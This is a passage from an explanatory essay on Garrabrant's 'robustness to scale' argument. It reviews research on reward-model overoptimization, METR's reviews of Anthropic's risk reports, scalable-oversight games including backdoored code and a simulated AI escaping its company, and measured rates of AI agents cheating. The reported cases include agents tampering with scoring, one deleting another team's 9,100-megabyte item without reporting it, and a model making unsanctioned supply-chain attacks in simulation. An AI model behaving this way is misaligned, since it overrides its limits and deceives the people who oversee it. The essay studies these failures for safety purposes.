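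Garrabrant's original essay describes only the danger of a weak checker. In the comments on *Subsystem Alignment*, a reader asked how the part of an agent that forms beliefs could be too strong. Garrabrant answered that it might slightly distort its picture of the world to trick the rest of the agent into giving it more control, then use that control to make the world more predictable. If the goal is to minimize surprise, he wrote, "you should destroy all the surprising things". He called the scenario pretty unrealistic and thought a real system would be more likely to go wrong in some random direction. David Manheim offered more ordinary examples, such as a self-driving car that isn't sure how badly a collision at 35 miles per hour injures a pedestrian and should not run the experiment to find out.

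Shah objected that the argument assumes subsystems with long-term goals. When he writes a post, he said, he aims only to write a good post and doesn't think about his life's goals, yet he doesn't recheck every word or compress every sentence as far as possible. A subsystem could similarly have limited time, a restricted set of actions, or only normal strategies available. This is a good reply for subsystems that people design, but designers who find subsystems by searching may not know what limits those subsystems have.

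The user nostalgebraist, who builds machine-learning models at work, doubted that the problem needs new theory in most cases. One of these models can only choose which items from a list to show a user. Not much could go wrong, nostalgebraist thought, if a superhuman AI replaced it but could only produce the same kind of output. Manheim replied that designers can't pass the agent's full goal down to a subsystem, so the subsystem may pursue the wrong thing however capable it is. That explains why a subsystem might choose badly, but it doesn't show that one limited to choosing from a list could do much harm. The case for worrying about relative scale is much stronger when a subsystem writes plans or code that the rest of the system will carry out.

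## What measurements on AI systems show

Researchers have since measured several things that Garrabrant and his critics could only argue about. The studies weren't meant to test his essay, and none can confirm or refute it as a whole, but each bears on a particular claim that he or a critic made.

### Optimizing a stand-in for the true goal

Garrabrant's check for scaling up is to imagine that an AI has fully maximized its objective. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of what happens as an AI approaches that point. It studies reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use these predictions to train language models, but the predictions are imperfect, so a reward model only approximates what people want.

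Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They had this model compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of the comparisons to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized answers against the small models and tracked how the large model scored them.

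In the simplest method, best-of-*n*, a language model writes *n* answers and the small reward model picks its favorite. As *n* grows, the true score first rises and then falls, following the formula

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*).

*R* is the gain in true score over unoptimized answers, and *d* measures how far selection shifts the answers from what the language model would normally write. *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-*n*, that divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, with the natural logarithm. The constant *α* sets how fast the true score rises at first, and *β* sets how fast the stand-in's mistakes reduce the gain.

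The slope of the curve is *α* − 2*βd*, which is zero at *d* = *α*/2*β*. The true score peaks there, with a gain of *α*²/4*β*. At twice that distance the whole gain has gone, and any further selection leaves the answers worse than if nobody had optimized them. With the made-up values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, the peak is at *d* = 2.5:

| Answers to choose from | *d* | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
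| about 6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| about 150 | 2 | 1.2 |
| about 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 1.2 |
| about 24 million | 4 | 0.8 |
| about 200 billion | 5 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The last two rows are far beyond the range they tested.

The small reward model's own score keeps rising past the peak, so a developer who watched only that score would see no warning. This is good evidence that a scheme can work under mild optimization and fail under strong optimization. It also somewhat supports Garrabrant's advice not to push fragile systems too far, because there is a best point to stop. But Gao and colleagues could find it only because they had the true scores, and a developer would need fresh human judgments instead.

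The study provides less evidence about what happens when the AI itself becomes more capable. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimization. They had thought a larger model might overoptimize faster, but the two models' true scores peaked at almost the same *d*, and the gaps between their predicted and true scores were almost the same too. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and neither model was capable enough to manipulate the reward model on purpose. Gao and colleagues took this kind of failure from a 2018 classification by David Manheim and Garrabrant, and warned that their formulas might no longer hold once models are capable of such manipulation.

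*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes a similar pattern in training methods that use no separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*), fitted these results well, though a quadratic curve in *d* did about equally well.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a reward model can bear given the data behind it. In their mathematical model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

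√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data and *K* is the permitted KL divergence, or *d*². Once *K* passes roughly log *M*, more optimization brings no further benefit and may do harm. Doubling the useful amount of optimization therefore means squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million.

Aouad and colleagues tested the part about data with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When the judge's labels contained no noise, a curve based on √log *M* accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak score. They didn't test human judgments. If the result holds for those too, people would have to supply feedback at a rapidly growing rate to keep up with stronger optimization. That makes scaling up look harder than Gao's results alone suggest.

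### Safety that depends on limited capability

A recent safety assessment depended mainly on the weakness of the AI models it covered. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the conclusion as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

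The reasoning is that a catastrophe would require abilities the models don't have. This can be a good argument about the models it covers, but developers build each new model to do more than the last, and the argument stops applying once a model has the missing abilities. That model may still be safe, but believing so requires another reason. An argument based on good training could carry over to the newer model if the training still worked.

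The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) list the claim that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", alongside separate claims that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. One listed limitation is that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale", which is close to Garrabrant's concern.

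The review has limits as evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

It may also be hard to tell when a model has become too capable for such an argument to hold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

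### Whether stronger models cheat more

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published results suggesting that more capable AI systems cheat less, although one might expect them to cheat more if they are better at finding ways around restrictions. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte item that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

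OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. Their developers trained them differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of capability. Comparing models from one company helps a little. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, but Google presumably also changed its training between the two Gemini models.

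These results don't contradict Garrabrant, because he asks what happens when capability rises and the safety scheme stays the same, and here both changed. The low rates are better evidence for Rohin Shah's view that developers can notice a problem and repair their methods as they go. They also measure only how often a model cheats on these tasks, not what it could do if it tried.

Britain's AI Security Institute, or AISI, found a much less tidy pattern in cybersecurity tests. An automated monitor looked for runs in which a model broke the rules or went outside the task. According to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report on the results, all five models tried to cheat:

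| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The three OpenAI models show no steady trend. Even the widest gap among them, 67 attempts against 54 if each model had 475 runs, could easily be due to chance. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. AISI also thinks cheating depends largely on how developers train a model, not on capability alone.

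A later result goes against the optimistic reading of Gray Swan's figures. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in simulations more often than two earlier OpenAI models did.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that the consequences of cheating could grow as models become more capable, even if the rate stays constant, because stronger models may find methods that are more harmful and harder to detect. If a new model cheated half as often but did ten times as much damage each time, the expected damage would be five times as great.

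### Testing whether a component is good enough

One of Garrabrant's critics in 2018 saw little reason to worry about scaling down if designers can confirm that a component is well above the level it needs. Gao and colleagues varied the quality of one component, the reward model, and their results partly support the critic, though the study wasn't designed to test this claim.

Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance at predicting which answer the large model would prefer. Beyond that point they all improved with more data. With the same amount of data, larger reward models held up better under optimization, and this improved smoothly with size. Designers of such a reward model can probably estimate their margin of safety fairly well, because with plenty of data a slightly smaller version is only slightly worse.

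A simple test may not reveal how much optimization a reward model can withstand. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same error on comparisons held back from training would withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data, but found only weak evidence for this. If they were wrong, a reward model could do well on ordinary answers and still fail on answers an optimizer picked for their high scores.

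### Overseers weaker than the AI they oversee

Garrabrant's example of relative scale has a suggester that outgrows its verifier. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured contests of this general kind. They call the overseer the Guard and the model trying to defeat it the Houdini. Language models played both roles in four games:

- In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden killer through conversation.
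- In Debate, a judge reads two models arguing for opposite answers and picks one.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program and another looks for it.
- In Wargames, a simulated AI tries to escape from a company while a monitor tries to stop it.

Each model received two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, and they predict that the Guard wins with probability

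*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400)),

where *E*_G and *E*_H are the ratings of the Guard and the Houdini. Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues chose the ratings that best matched the actual results. They then compared them with each model's general capability, using its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers.

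In Debate, more capable judges earned higher ratings, but more capable debaters did not. Engels and colleagues expected debaters' ratings not to rise with capability because the two debaters work against each other. So a wide gap between judge and debaters seems to be a problem mainly because the judge is weak, rather than because the debaters are strong. This is encouraging for designs in which two strong systems argue against each other before a weaker one.

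The success rates are less encouraging. As the gap in general capability widens, the judge's estimated chance of success falls toward 50%, the same as flipping a coin. At a gap of 400 points, it is 51.7%. The estimates for the other games at that gap range from 9.4% to 13.5%, although a player choosing at random would almost never win those games.

All four estimates allow for the best available chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, and every check has to succeed. Suppose that both ratings rise point for point with general capability, that a Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini, and that the first overseer is 400 points less capable than the final AI. Checking that AI directly works 50% of the time. Adding one model in between raises the success rate only to 58%, because each of the two checks works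 76% of the time. Adding a second lowers it to about 56%.

The games also bear on Adam Shimi's doubt that a system's parts would differ much in power. In Backdoor Code, ability to win rose faster with general capability for the Houdini than for the Guard. The balance between the two roles can therefore shift as models improve, even if designers always use the same model for both. This supports the 2018 reply that a model may improve faster at one side of an asymmetric game.

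Stronger models won more often at Backdoor Code because they were better at producing a working program with a fault in it, not because they had learned to exploit the Guard's weaknesses. Once a model had produced such a program, the Guard was no more likely to miss the fault if the model was stronger. Garrabrant's mechanism, in which the suggester searches for whatever the verifier can't detect, doesn't appear in this result.

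Several limitations reduce confidence in the exact numbers. The tested models ranged from 1103 to 1377 on Chatbot Arena, a spread of only 274 points, so the estimates for a 400-point gap are extrapolations. The models date from early 2025 or before, and they deceived because they were instructed to. Debate used only 20 questions from each of four sets, and on one set the judges' ratings were mostly flat too.

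Researchers at the nonprofit FAR.AI studied attacks that try to make a language model misbehave. They compared the effects of giving the attacker more computing power and making the model larger. Increasing the model's size alone did not reliably protect it, and in some settings extra computing power favored the attacker. The attacker is outside the system, so this is only an analogy to Garrabrant's case, but it suggests that a model can grow and still fall behind its attackers.

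### How fast capability is growing

Garrabrant's closing argument relies on large differences in capability arriving quickly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) provides some evidence on this. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research.

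The doubled rate of progress leaves less time for Shah's plan of repairing safety methods along the way. If a method lasts for an amount of progress that used to take 12 months, developers now have six months to replace it. This doesn't contradict his assumption that progress is continuous, because a faster rate is not a sudden jump.

The estimate fits Garrabrant's picture of a logistic curve with most of the climb still ahead, since growth on such a curve speeds up only in the lower half. It doesn't show that progress follows a logistic curve or where the ceiling is. It also covers only one company and one kind of task, and faster progress on well-specified tasks needn't mean equally fast progress on vague ones. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several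 plausible interpretations.

Garrabrant also assumed that people would build the scaled-up systems. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic sped up even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slowing the growth of model capabilities. One company's behavior is limited evidence, but it favors Garrabrant's assumption over the hope that developers will hold back while their safety methods catch up.
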